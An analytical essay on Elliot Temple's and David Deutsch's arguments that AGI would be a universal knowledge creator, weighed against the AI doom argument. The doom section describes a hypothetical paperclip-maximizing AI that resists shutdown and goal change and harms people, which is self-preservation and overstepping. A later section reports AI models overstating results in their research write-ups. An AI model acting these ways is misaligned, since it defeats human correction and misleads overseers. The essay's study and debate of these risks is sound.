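# Elliot Temple's view of AGI as a universal knowledge creator, and his case against AI doom

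## Temple, Deutsch and the argument that AGI would destroy us

Elliot Temple, an independent philosophy writer, argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a person in the same sense that a human is. It would create knowledge as people do, by guessing and criticising the guesses, so it could not have a superior kind of thinking and would not forever pursue one fixed goal such as making paperclips. If he is right, the best-known argument that AI will kill or disempower everyone fails, and much of the research aimed at preventing this starts from a mistake about minds.

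Many writers use "AGI" for any system that matches people across most kinds of task. Temple and the physicist David Deutsch, whose work he builds on, use it only for a program that can create new explanations as a human can. A program could therefore be extremely capable, even dangerous, without being an AGI in Temple's sense.

### Temple and Deutsch

Temple calls his philosophy Critical Fallibilism. He says it builds most on critical rationalism, Karl Popper's theory that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism of those guesses. Popper denied that anyone learns by induction, or inferring general theories from observed cases. Temple writes as "curi" on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI risk.

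Temple knew Deutsch personally. In a comment on *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a LessWrong critique of a Deutsch talk, a user who is evidently Temple wrote "Deutsch was my mentor". In the discussion of *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion* (curi, 2017), his open letter to an AI safety institute, Temple called himself "the most important editor" of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), other than Deutsch himself. The LessWrong user ChristianKl disputed how important that role was, pointing out that the book does not list Temple as an editor, thanks him among friends and colleagues, and names someone else as copy-editor. Temple answered that Deutsch had put the word "especially" before his name, and had also told him directly.

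In the acknowledgements, Deutsch thanks "especially Elliot Temple and my copy-editor, Bob Davenport" for reading drafts and suggesting many corrections. This is good evidence that Temple played a serious role, but not that his role was larger than Davenport's. Temple is the only source for the private remark. He has since become less enthusiastic about Deutsch and taken down his website about the book in protest, but his posts on AGI still rely on the book.

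Those posts are also influenced by classical liberalism, which stresses individual rights, and by Taking Children Seriously, a parenting movement that Deutsch helped to found and that, as curi explains it, rejects the use of force against children. Someone with these commitments is likely to ask whether a plan to build a mind with preset values is coercive before considering the engineering.

### The texts

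Temple has made his case in short posts, many of them addressed to people who disagree with him. He published the first ones within about three weeks in the autumn of 2017. On October 31 he posted *Questions about AGI's Importance* to LessWrong. It consists of three questions. The first is "Why expect AGIs to be better at thinking than human beings?" and the others ask whether hardware is what limits human thinking, and whether anyone has thought much about parenting and educating an AGI. The first replies dealt with evolution and chess programs. Temple and the user Lumifer were soon arguing about how someone learns that there is a rock in front of him, and they continued until the nested comments stopped loading properly. Temple considered this relevant because he thinks nobody can say what an AGI would be like without first explaining how minds learn.

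The open letter followed on November 22. It was addressed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in California that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and it started another argument about induction. In the top-voted reply to curi's letter, the user jimrandomh objected that Temple was trying "to create a social obligation to read ten thousand words of your writing". Another user, gjm, said that Temple had dropped an earlier discussion of induction because gjm was not following "Paths Forward", Temple's own rules for debate. Temple asked in return what would happen if he, Popper and Deutsch were right: "how will y'all stop being wrong?" Readers voted both posts below zero, according to the list of posts by curi.

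Temple states his view most sharply in two later blog posts, "Discussing Animal Intelligence" (number 2256 on his blog) and "AGI Alignment and Karl Popper" (2541). Their numbers place them after the open letter (2065), and both had appeared by January 5, 2023, when an anonymous commenter was already quoting the second. The commenter pasted passages from both under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post by Olle Häggström (2022), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, and pressed him for an answer. The quotations from Temple below come from the commenter's transcription.

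Häggström replied at some length about Deutsch and free will, but he declined to take on Temple, whom he called a poorly informed critic. He wrote that the field has too few people and too much to do, so one has to choose what to read partly by who the author is. That is a fair reason for not reading something, but it leaves open whether what it says is true. Häggström also complained of non sequiturs in the Popper post but did not identify them. AI-risk writers have addressed their more substantial replies to Deutsch.

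Temple was still discussing AGI in April 2026. Posting as "Elliot", he wrote 21 of the 39 posts in *AGI, LLMs, CR and CF* (Elliot, Lebowski and colleagues, 2026), a thread that ran for a few days on his forum. In the title, "LLMs" are large language models (the technology behind chatbots), "CR" is critical rationalism and "CF" is Critical Fallibilism. The thread also links to an article on his website, "Artificial General Intelligence Speculations".

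### Persons as universal explainers

Deutsch's idea about minds starts from computing. A pocket calculator can only do arithmetic, but a general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Later machines can improve on its speed and memory, but not on the range of things it can compute.

Deutsch thinks understanding has the same structure. He defines a person as a universal explainer, a being that can understand anything that can be explained. What the being is made of makes no difference, so humans are persons and an AGI would be one too. He claims that a human with enough time, interest and paper could understand any explanation, not that everyone understands quantum theory or could learn it within a month.

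From this he concludes, in a passage the commenter quoted to Häggström, that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He allows for human-style thinking that runs faster and with more working memory, and for machines that take over the drudgery. But he rules out a scientist or philosopher, artificial or not, whose arguments humans would be inherently incapable of following.

Temple calls a mind with the same capacity a "universal knowledge creator", meaning that it can create any knowledge that any mind can create. His supporters treat this property as all or nothing. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by one of his supporters, claims that dogs and the Go-playing program AlphaGo create no knowledge at all, and that nothing can surpass humans at creating it.

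### The doom argument

The argument Temple opposes has no single official text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, begins *AGI Ruin* by admitting that he has several times failed to write a well-organised list of reasons AGI would destroy us, because readers have different ideas about why it would be survivable and want different points addressed first. The basic argument is as follows.

1. Machines can become far more capable than people at getting what they aim for.
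2. How capable a machine is does not settle what it aims for.
3. Most aims give a machine reason to gather resources, stay in operation and resist changes to its aims.
4. So a machine of this kind with a badly specified aim would probably be a catastrophe for humanity.

People often state the first premise in terms of minds. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction, defines a superintelligence as "a mind that is much more intelligent than any human". But the argument requires only that something have the capability, whether or not it is a mind.

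The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named it and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The "more or less" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version in 2013, arguing that extremely intelligent agents with almost arbitrary goals can exist, and that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. Neither claimed that every pairing is equally likely. But if the thesis is true, a machine's intelligence, however great, doesn't guarantee that it will be decent.

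Bostrom's paper also sets out the third premise, instrumental convergence. He argued that a few intermediate goals will usually help an agent, whatever its final goal: surviving, keeping that final goal unchanged, thinking better, improving its technology and gaining more resources.

The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a very capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it ranks possible futures only by how many paperclips they contain. More steel and energy mean more paperclips, so it tries to acquire both. It can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. If its makers tried to give it a kinder goal, it would judge the change by its current goal and resist, because a future in which it cared about human happiness would contain fewer paperclips. It would harm people because they are in its way and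 are made of atoms it could use, not because it hates or fears them.

Bostrom and others offer the paperclip example as an illustration, not a forecast. The paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out what people care about, so "no one would build that" is a weak answer. The absurdity of the goal helps because no one will suppose that the machine has some wise purpose humans have missed. But the threat doesn't require an absurd goal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik imagines a rogue AI that colonises the galaxy and does very interesting science and engineering, without necessarily respecting human values. He also expects AI to arrive gradually, so the worry doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability.

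The conclusion is conditional, so a prediction of doom needs two more claims, that developers will probably specify the goal badly and that nobody will manage to correct or stop the machine in time. AI-risk writers argue for both claims, but they disagree more about them than about the premises.

### Where Temple's objections land

Temple answers the first premise by arguing that an AGI will at best be universal, as humans already are, and so "It won't dramatically outthink us." In "Discussing Animal Intelligence", he writes that giving an AGI a processor a thousand times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as having a thousand people work on something. He therefore denies a difference in kind but grants a potentially enormous difference in quantity, and the first premise, as stated above, requires only capability. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*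 concludes that AIs "would be no more a threat than evil humans currently are", but this may be less reassuring than it sounds if AIs are equivalent to several thousand evil humans who never sleep.

Temple's argument against the second premise is about control. He thinks researchers who want "friendly AI", the older name for AI with reliably good goals, are trying to take a universal system and "limit it with no workarounds". He considers this hopeless unless they are willing to lose nearly everything the system can do. A mind able to criticise any idea could presumably criticise the goal it started with. Temple is discussing goals that safety researchers would like to install in that passage, but his reasoning, if sound, applies just as well to a silly goal such as making paperclips, so an AGI couldn't be stuck with that either.

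This objection is reassuring only if the first one also holds. If Temple were right that nobody can fix an AGI's goals, but wrong that an AGI could not greatly outdo humanity, people would face a vastly more capable being whose goals nobody could secure.

He doesn't reply separately to instrumental convergence in these passages. He summarizes the worry as "maybe AGIs will want to turn us into paperclips for some reason", with "for some reason" in place of the step that the third premise supplies.

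Temple also objects on moral grounds. He says AGIs should have full rights and citizenship, and that an AGI with built-in mind control would be "our slave". This is an objection to the remedy, and it could be a good one even if the danger were real, because it is compatible with all four steps of the argument.

"AGI Alignment and Karl Popper" describes most work on both AGI and alignment (making an AI's goals or behaviour fit what people intend) as "an implicit bet that Popper is wrong". The doom argument set out above does not mention induction or any other theory of knowledge, and its defenders could fairly say that a machine that outmanoeuvres people is dangerous however it learned to do so. But Temple's first two objections depend on Popper. Temple thinks there is only one grade of mind, and that every goal in a mind is open to criticism, because of what he thinks creating knowledge consists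 of.

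## What creating knowledge means, and whether today's AI does it

### Guesses and criticism

Temple takes his account of learning from Popper. He writes on LessWrong that people create knowledge through "an evolutionary process of conjectures and refutations". The process starts with a problem, which can be anything someone wants to explain or put right. Suppose a houseplant is wilting. Its owner guesses that it needs water, but when she criticises the guess she rejects it, because the soil is already wet. She then guesses that she has watered it too much. She can't find anything wrong with that idea, so she stops watering, and the plant recovers. The second guess has survived, but she now wants to know why the pot doesn't drain, which is a new problem.

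Nobody has found a fault in her guess so far, but someone may find one later, so she hasn't proved it. Criticism doesn't have to involve an experiment. In the discussion of his open letter, curi says people reject most testable hypotheses without testing them, because they are bad explanations or contradict themselves.

Temple gave a longer account on LessWrong in late 2017, under his post *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?*. He insists that learning is evolution "literally, not analogously". Evolution needs things that replicate with variations, and some way of weeding out the variants. Genes evolve this way, and so do ideas, which people vary by guessing and weed out by criticism. He defines knowledge as "problem-solving information", or information adapted to a purpose. This definition doesn't require a mind, so the genes that build a bird's wing contain knowledge too.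 He also says evolution is the only explanation anyone has devised of how knowledge can be created.

This leaves out where the guesses come from. One commenter complained that people apparently produce them "by some unspecified process that's definitely not induction". Temple answered that nobody should expect to learn the theory from a few brief comments. He admits that critical rationalism is hard to turn into computer code or mathematics, but thinks this doesn't matter if every rival fails completely. That may be a fair defence of a philosophy, but anyone who wants to build an AGI or predict what one would be like needs to know how a mind comes up with ideas worth criticising, and Temple doesn't have an answer.

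### The case against induction

Most people would say that the plant's owner also learns from experience in a simpler way: she has seen many plants recover when she stopped overwatering them, so she expects the next one to recover. Temple denies that she, or anyone, learns like this. His main argument is that infinitely many patterns fit any set of observations. Suppose someone has measured a quantity at *n* points, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the formula *f*(*x*) fits every measurement. Then so does

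*f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₙ)

for any number *c*, because the added part is zero at every point measured so far. Each value of *c* gives a different prediction for the next point. Being told to expect the pattern to continue is no help, because all of these are patterns and they continue differently.

In recent comments, Temple criticizes induction mainly for lacking a clear method, rather than for giving poor results. He says nobody has set out steps a person could follow to induce a theory, with a worked example and a rule for which pattern to pick, and that he has been asking for this for years.

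The usual rule is to pick the simplest pattern. Solomonoff induction, which many LessWrong users regard as the ideal version of this rule, makes it exact. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program, throws out the programs whose output contradicts the data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of code. Temple objects that a shorter idea is not necessarily truer, since it is easy to shorten an idea by leaving out the explanation or the answers to critics. He also points out that an idea that is short in English may be long in code, although most people's preference for simple explanations comes from English. And he asks how anyone knows that simplicity is a good guide. Inductivists should have to learn this by induction, but they defend it to him with ordinary explanatory arguments, so he thinks they are relying on another, unstated theory of knowledge.

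Commenters under his post made two good replies. One tried to show that simple models end up more probable without anyone favouring them. A model with three yes-or-no settings has 8 versions, so each starts with a probability of 1/8. A model with ten has 1,024 versions, so each starts with 1/1,024. If the best version of each model fits the data equally well, the simple model's version remains more probable. This works only if someone first gives the two models equal chances, which is an assumption about the world that doesn't come from the data.

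The other reply used the "no free lunch" theorems, machine learning results that imply, roughly, that nothing can learn from data without some initial preference among hypotheses. The commenter granted that nobody knows why a preference for simplicity works, only that it has worked so far.

That seems to support about half of Temple's case, since data alone don't determine a theory. But Temple also denies that humans, or even simple organisms, can do induction at all, and this doesn't follow. A learner that starts with a suitable preference can predict very well, even if no one can justify that preference.

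Popper's method needs something similar, because infinitely many guesses have also survived every test so far. "The sun will rise every day until next Tuesday" is one of them. When the LessWrong user Viliam raised a hypothesis about a fairy that appears once a proton passes a certain speed, curi called it "arbitrary, underspecified nonsense" rather than asking for an experiment, and said that one can criticise a whole category of such ideas at once. He is right about the fairy. But a Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to theories and updates them on evidence, would give the fairy a very low starting probability, so the two would take much the same hypotheses seriously.

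### Does Temple rely on induction himself?

Viliam pressed this point under the open letter, arguing that nobody can reason about the real world without expecting the laws of physics to be at least roughly the same yesterday, today and tomorrow. Without that expectation, he wrote, there isn't even an argument against "last Thursdayism", the idea that the world came into existence last Thursday complete with everyone's memories.

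Viliam also thought Temple was using probabilities without the numbers. Temple holds that an argument either settles an issue or doesn't, and he refuses to choose between ideas by adding up how plausible they are. In his later comments, he says "I don't want Mexican food" can settle whether to go to Taco Bell, but "tacos are yummy" can't, because the restaurant might still be too far away. Viliam saw this as rounding a scale from 0% to 100% into a few categories, such as "falsified", "open debate" and "not falsified, and supported by a convincing critical argument".

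A supporter of Temple's who posted as "Fallibilist" called this the old argument that critical rationalism secretly relies on induction, and told Viliam to look up the published answers. The reply's only substantive point was that events have probabilities but theories don't. Viliam had given the example of two barrels, one with mostly white balls and one with mostly black. If someone picks a barrel at random and draws four white balls and one black, it is easy to calculate which barrel it probably was. Fallibilist had no objection to that, but nobody picked the laws of physics at random from a set of options. This is a fair answer to the example, and Bayesians do have trouble saying where their starting probabilities should come from. curi's reply was mostly abuse. He called Viliam "grossly ignorant" of critical rationalism and said that Viliam was mixing five versions of induction with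 half of Popper.

Neither of them dealt with the point about physics. A Popperian could say that the stability of physical laws is itself a guess, which nobody inferred from the past and which has survived criticism better than its rivals. On this view, people expect the sun to rise because their best explanation of the solar system implies it. That position is coherent, but someone who guesses that patterns will last, and drops the ones that fail, will behave very much like someone doing induction. When another opponent suggested that the two might be the same thing, Temple objected that this stretched the word "induction" too far. He may be right, but what a machine can learn doesn't depend on which word we use.

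### The bet that Popper is wrong

Temple's conclusion about AI depends on the strong version of his claim. He thinks AGI researchers are trying to create a mind through induction, and alignment researchers are afraid of what would happen if they succeeded. In his view, both groups are betting that Popper was wrong. If Popper was right, he says in a passage quoted on Häggström's blog, "many people are wasting their careers" and scaring the public for nothing. Other followers of Deutsch agree. Brett Hall says in his notes for a podcast episode, *Ep 248 AI and philosophy of science*, that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the people who want to speed AI up all make the same mistake about how new explanations arise, and that almost no one in the field thinks the philosophy of science is relevant.

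But the researchers may not have made this bet. Training a neural network means adjusting a huge number of internal values, a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces its errors. Many researchers call this learning from data, but a Popperian could just as well call it trial and error. If Popper is right and the trained network can still do something difficult, the sensible conclusion is that its training was never induction in the sense he ruled out. The researchers would be making the bet only if critical rationalism implied that such systems can't become very capable, and Temple doesn't show that it does.

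Whether anyone has answered him is contentious. curi's open letter ended with a score of −12 and 162 comments, many of them about his manner. JenniferRM asked for a series of posts explaining in plain language what induction is and why people believed in it. He replied that such material already existed and that people who wouldn't read it wouldn't read a new version either. Kaj_Sotala told him that writing isn't finished until it can persuade its intended readers.

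Five years later, the anonymous commenter on Häggström's blog was still asking whether any AI safety researcher would engage with the argument. Häggström advised Temple to learn the subject properly and then put his case more articulately. The commenter asked what "better things" researchers had to do than find out whether their whole approach was mistaken. Häggström suggested that the commenter ask around among the field's hundreds of researchers.

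The complaint that nobody answers is only partly fair. Viliam and the commenters who brought up priors did discuss induction rather than Temple's manners, but only in forum comments. Häggström had a chance to reply on induction and didn't. Temple's terms probably discouraged replies. In *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?* he offers to answer any published criticism of Popper, on condition that the person who cites it will study critical rationalism if the criticism turns out to be mistaken.

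### What an AGI would have to do

The clearest account of what this means for a program comes from an anonymous member of the Fallible Ideas discussion group. In the thread *Interesting Article*, Bruce Nielson (2018) asked whether anyone else was interested in applying Popper's theories to AI, and the member replied with a list of what was missing. Temple later told Nielson off for taking offence and described the anonymous post as substantive, but didn't discuss its details.

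According to the anonymous member, an AI must be able to brainstorm ideas and criticise them. Criticisms are ideas too, so the programmer shouldn't code them as a separate kind of thing. If one idea criticises another, either could be mistaken, and the program needs a way to work out which. The program would also have to use its ideas as code. A person who learns a better way to check an argument thinks differently from then on, whereas most programs keep their instructions fixed and separate from the data they work on.

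It follows that nothing the designer supplies can be the final authority on what counts as an error. The member's example was the "evolutionary" algorithm, a kind of program that makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. A human writes the scoring rule, usually a simple one, and the program can change it only within narrow limits if at all. So it can get better at what the rule measures, but it can't discover that the rule is a bad one. (Whether a mind could go on to revise all of its own goals is a further question.)

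Nielson's correspondent also said in 2018 that nobody was working on a general way of storing human-like ideas. That claim is less convincing now, because a language model can write an idea, an objection and a reply as text, and each affects what it writes next. This is roughly what he asked for when he said criticisms should be ideas like any other. He would still have a case about the scoring rule, since developers decide what to reward in training, and a model doesn't change the rule by criticising it in a conversation.

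Temple himself was blunter when someone brought up programs that learn. He answered that they don't: "The coders are the knowledge creators and the machine does grunt work." This reasonably describes a program that tries out chess moves by rules its programmers wrote, but it is harder to apply when a program produces something its programmers didn't know.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a failed invention

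On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It also reports that Lean's users certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks.

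The proof is knowledge by Temple's definition, since it is information that solves a problem. It didn't come from the coders, because nobody at Anthropic had a proof to put in. Building the system that found it doesn't make them its creators, any more than teaching Einstein made his teachers the creators of relativity.

A better answer is that Alpöge supplied the ideas. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". On that account, the decisive conjecture could have been human, but it is hard to call Claude's part grunt work if an expert in the subject couldn't keep up with it.

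A Deutschian could also point out that Lean decides whether a proof is valid, so Claude never had to question the standard itself, and what it did may have been a very large search against a fixed test. But biological evolution can't question its standards either, and Temple says that evolution creates knowledge. He would therefore have to say that Claude's knowledge is like that of genes, useful but without explanations. Deutsch does draw such a distinction, but *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, by a supporter of Temple's, says that a program like AlphaGo has no knowledge at all.

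Another result from the same autumn fits Temple's view better. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. In Popper's terms, they produced guesses but were poor at criticising them, which is about what one would expect from a system that lacks the capacity for criticism.

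Still, this was one task, and most human researchers would presumably fail to reinvent a given discovery on demand. A score of 15% also looks more like weak ability than no ability. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can invent.

Deutsch's followers have an answer to both results. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Darwin didn't derive evolution from measurements of beaks, and that language models, which recombine text, can't create new explanations just by getting bigger. They also lack curiosity and don't choose their own problems. As far as anyone has reported, Claude didn't decide on its own to study prime numbers. But many mathematicians produce new proofs while working on problems that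 other people set.

If proving the Riemann hypothesis takes no creation of knowledge, then a system that creates none can settle a question that defeated mathematicians for 167 years. People who find Temple's view reassuring would then have to explain why such a system couldn't also design a weapon or outmanoeuvre a government. The more difficult achievements they attribute to recombination, the less reassuring it is to claim that today's AI does nothing else. Popper would also have objected that the claim that no program creates knowledge is hard to criticise unless its defenders specify beforehand what a program would have to do to refute it.

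Temple hasn't specified this in his LessWrong comments, where he mentions language models only in passing. He says Claude's safety filters paused a chat he was having about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. When an opponent pasted in an answer from ChatGPT, Temple replied that he wouldn't debate it. The thread about language models on his own forum dates from April 2026, seven months before the Riemann proof.

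Deutsch has been more willing to say what would convince him. In a public conversation in 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced by a future model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said he thought he would. Hall devotes a segment of his episode to the proposal as a new test for AGI. Claude's proof doesn't pass it, because people had identified the Riemann hypothesis as worth solving long before there were computers. But using this test means accepting that a language model could pass it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models can only rearrange what people have already written.

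## Whether an AGI could outthink people

If a future program passed Deutsch's test, Deutsch and Temple would have to accept it as a person, but both would still deny that it could be a better kind of thinker than a human.

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program.
2. A human mind can create any explanation that any mind can create.
3. Nothing is more universal than universal, so no mind can have a wider range than a human one.
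4. An AGI's abilities could therefore differ from ours only through speed and memory.

Deutsch concludes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal." Temple draws a more practical conclusion about an AGI in a passage the commenter quoted on Häggström's blog: "It won't be super powerful." But the argument is about what a mind could ever understand, and power also depends on how quickly it reaches that understanding and what resources that takes.

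### From a universal computer to a universal mind

In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch defends the argument at length in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He splits it into hardware and software. A brain can run any program, he says, except those that need more time or memory than it has. For example, some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer to solve than the universe will last. But people can add speed and memory. Anyone who builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argues, can use the same technology to speed up brains.

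Temple applies this even to love and mathematical insight. If either depended on a special part of the brain that someone lacked, that part would work by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the right signals could do its job.

The software half is harder to defend, because a brain that can run any program doesn't guarantee a mind that can reach any explanation. A critic who replied to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* on LessWrong made this point by saying that a programmer isn't just a superset of the programs they write. Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind, and the essay says much the same about a dog's. Neither animal can follow quantum theory, so on this view the difference between them and us lies in the program.

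The essay argues that a universal mind is easier to build than one that can guess and criticise only about certain subjects, just as washing machines contain general-purpose chips because a partly universal chip would be harder to make. This may explain why no subject is off limits to people, but it doesn't show that they will be able to come up with the right guess in every subject.

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch disagrees, and tells Patel that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why, although he grants that no experiment could refute his own view that problems are soluble. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a mostly sympathetic essay, reports a further argument that things we couldn't understand would affect things we can, so a barrier anywhere would leave us understanding nothing. If relativity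 were beyond us, for instance, we couldn't understand how planets move. But people understood the planets quite well with Newton's theory for two centuries before Einstein, so failing to understand one thing doesn't always stop us from understanding the things it affects.

The LessWrong critic thought Deutsch had the burden of proof, just as he would if he claimed that humans could jump to any height. Deutsch also calls people "universal constructors", able to build anything that physics allows. The critic wrote that by this logic a person is an office block, since a person could in theory build machines that would build one. The essay's author replied that people on the African savannah couldn't build a nuclear reactor, but they had the potential to, and their descendants did. That is a good reason to take human potential seriously, but the outcome of a conflict depends on what people can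 do at the time.

### Universal minds that differ a great deal

People vary widely in what they manage to understand. Patel cited a survey that put 21–24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's licence, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said the number was too large for defective hardware to explain. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

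Patel countered that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which fits inherited hardware better. Deutsch suggested that parents might be unknowingly responding to some unidentified trait. That is possible, but it looks like the kind of guess Popper warned against, made to protect a theory from an awkward result. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* accepts that hardware differences come down to speed and memory, but observes that we don't think the village idiot just needs more time to make Einstein's discoveries.

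Even if Deutsch is right about all this, an AGI might still outthink people. If the difference between Einstein and someone who can't read a licence is entirely software, then equally universal minds can differ enormously because of their software. An AGI might have better software than Einstein's. People might be able to learn it from the AGI, but that could take years, and Hall's Mandarin example shows that they might not bother.

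Someone on LessWrong made a similar point in 2017, replying to Temple's question about why AGIs should think better than humans. They predicted that AI would think over 10,000 times faster, a figure they called arbitrary but conservative. They also expected it to be qualitatively smarter, because a far better algorithm than evolution would build its software. As evidence about speed, they cited the facts that signals in the brain travel at a millionth of the speed of light and that neurons fire about 100 times a second. The brain's parts are slow, but billions of them work at once, so we can't infer from their slowness how fast a whole artificial mind would run.

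The prediction about better software is also a guess. Humans may be able to understand any such software, as Deutsch would presumably say. But people who write chess programs understand them and still lose to them, because nobody can run the program in their head at a useful speed.

### A thousand people's worth of thinking

Temple says an AGI with 1,000 times a brain's computing power would be worth "very roughly" 1,000 people, so his own view allows for a large advantage. A simple example, which is not his, shows that this comparison depends on how the machine uses its power.

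Suppose a computer runs a single mind 1,000 times faster than human speed. That mind would do a year's thinking in about 8.8 hours.

A thousand people can't do that, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction *s* of a task has to happen in sequence and *n* people share the rest equally, they finish faster than one person would by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

With *s* = 0.1 and *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 9.9. A job that would take one person a year takes a thousand people about 37 days. Adding more people hardly helps, since the factor cannot exceed ten. For a task like this, the fast mind is about a hundred times quicker than the crowd Temple compares it to.

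But the fast mind may also have to wait. If the tenth of the year's work that can't be shared out is growing crystals or running a clinical trial, the fast mind also needs about 37 days by the same formula, and each day of waiting would be like nearly three years to it. A thousand people can also make different guesses and criticise one another's, while a single mind might spend all its extra time refining one mistake. Temple's "very roughly" stated estimate is therefore fair for a good deal of laboratory science, but probably much too low for mathematics, programming or planning, where there is less to wait for.

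*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* goes further than Temple and denies that faster hardware directly speeds up the creation of knowledge. It says people don't use their brains' full computing capacity, and that bad ideas hold them back by blocking better ones. The critic found it odd that evolution would produce an organ that uses so much energy and then leave it idle, and proposed a chess match in which both sides would use the same program. The critic's copy would run on the hardware used for AlphaZero, a champion game-playing AI, and the other copy on a 486, a processor from 1989.

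A follower of Temple's could answer that chess programs don't create knowledge. But the essay's claim about hardware also conflicts with Temple's, because if speed made so little difference, a thousand times the computing power wouldn't be worth close to a thousand people. Speed would still help a mind with a bad idea, since a mistake that would normally take it ten years to recognize would take less than four days at 1,000 times the speed.

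### Fifty problems in physics

Nobody has yet run a humanlike mind at 1,000 times human speed, but there are good measurements of how cheaply machines can do some expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and ordinary software tools, solved 49 of the 50. The run cost $116.28, about $2.33 per problem.

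One problem Astra solved was to find a quantity in the theory of black holes by adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. This took about a day even for someone who co-wrote the original paper. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a few other experts could have solved it, and that they would have needed several days. The researchers also thought at first that Astra had got several other problems wrong, but when they checked with the experts, the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems.

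This is a recent development. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that AI had left most of their research-level problems unsolved.

Chandra and colleagues call their own problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which someone applies known techniques to a new case. They say agents are poor at noticing that a problem is too hard and switching to a related one that is easier and just as interesting. They also find that agents lack physicists' taste in problems. As of October 2026, no agent working alone had made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although agents had solved important open problems in mathematics. Results were less impressive in *PHYRD*, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions of existing theories and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without outside help, the models solved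 between 18.60% and 74.42% of the problems. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors remained.

This is all consistent with Deutsch's view, because humans can do every calculation Astra did. Temple could add that Astra isn't an AGI, whether or not it creates any knowledge. But no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, and none would work for $2.33 a day. Two minds can have the same range in Deutsch's sense and still differ this much in breadth of expertise and price.

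### What the doom argument needs

Häggström made the practical objection to Deutsch in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Even if human intelligence has universal reach, he wrote, people currently have plenty of shortcomings, so Deutsch's theory doesn't rule out robots that can exterminate them. Such a gap in military power would surely be one "important sense" in which humans and AIs weren't equal.

The anonymous commenter complained that the book had cut important parts of Deutsch's passage, and posted the full passage. The missing lines include Deutsch's concession about speed and working memory. They make Deutsch sound less out of touch than Häggström suggests, but they also support Häggström's argument, since an army that plans faster has an advantage.

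On the blog, Häggström added that if being a universal explainer meant that robots couldn't wipe out humanity, it would also mean that he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The commenter replied that Deutsch had never argued that people were safe from robots, and asked whether Häggström really believed he had, a question Häggström didn't answer.

The commenter has a point, because Deutsch's passage is mainly about whether minds can be superhuman. But Deutsch begins it with Vernor Vinge's prediction that once such minds exist "the human era will be over", and says that universality rules this out. A reader could easily take that as reassurance about humanity's future. The analogy works better against Temple, who does say that an AGI wouldn't be super powerful, because an ordinary player who could come to understand every move of a game against Carlsen afterwards would still lose it.

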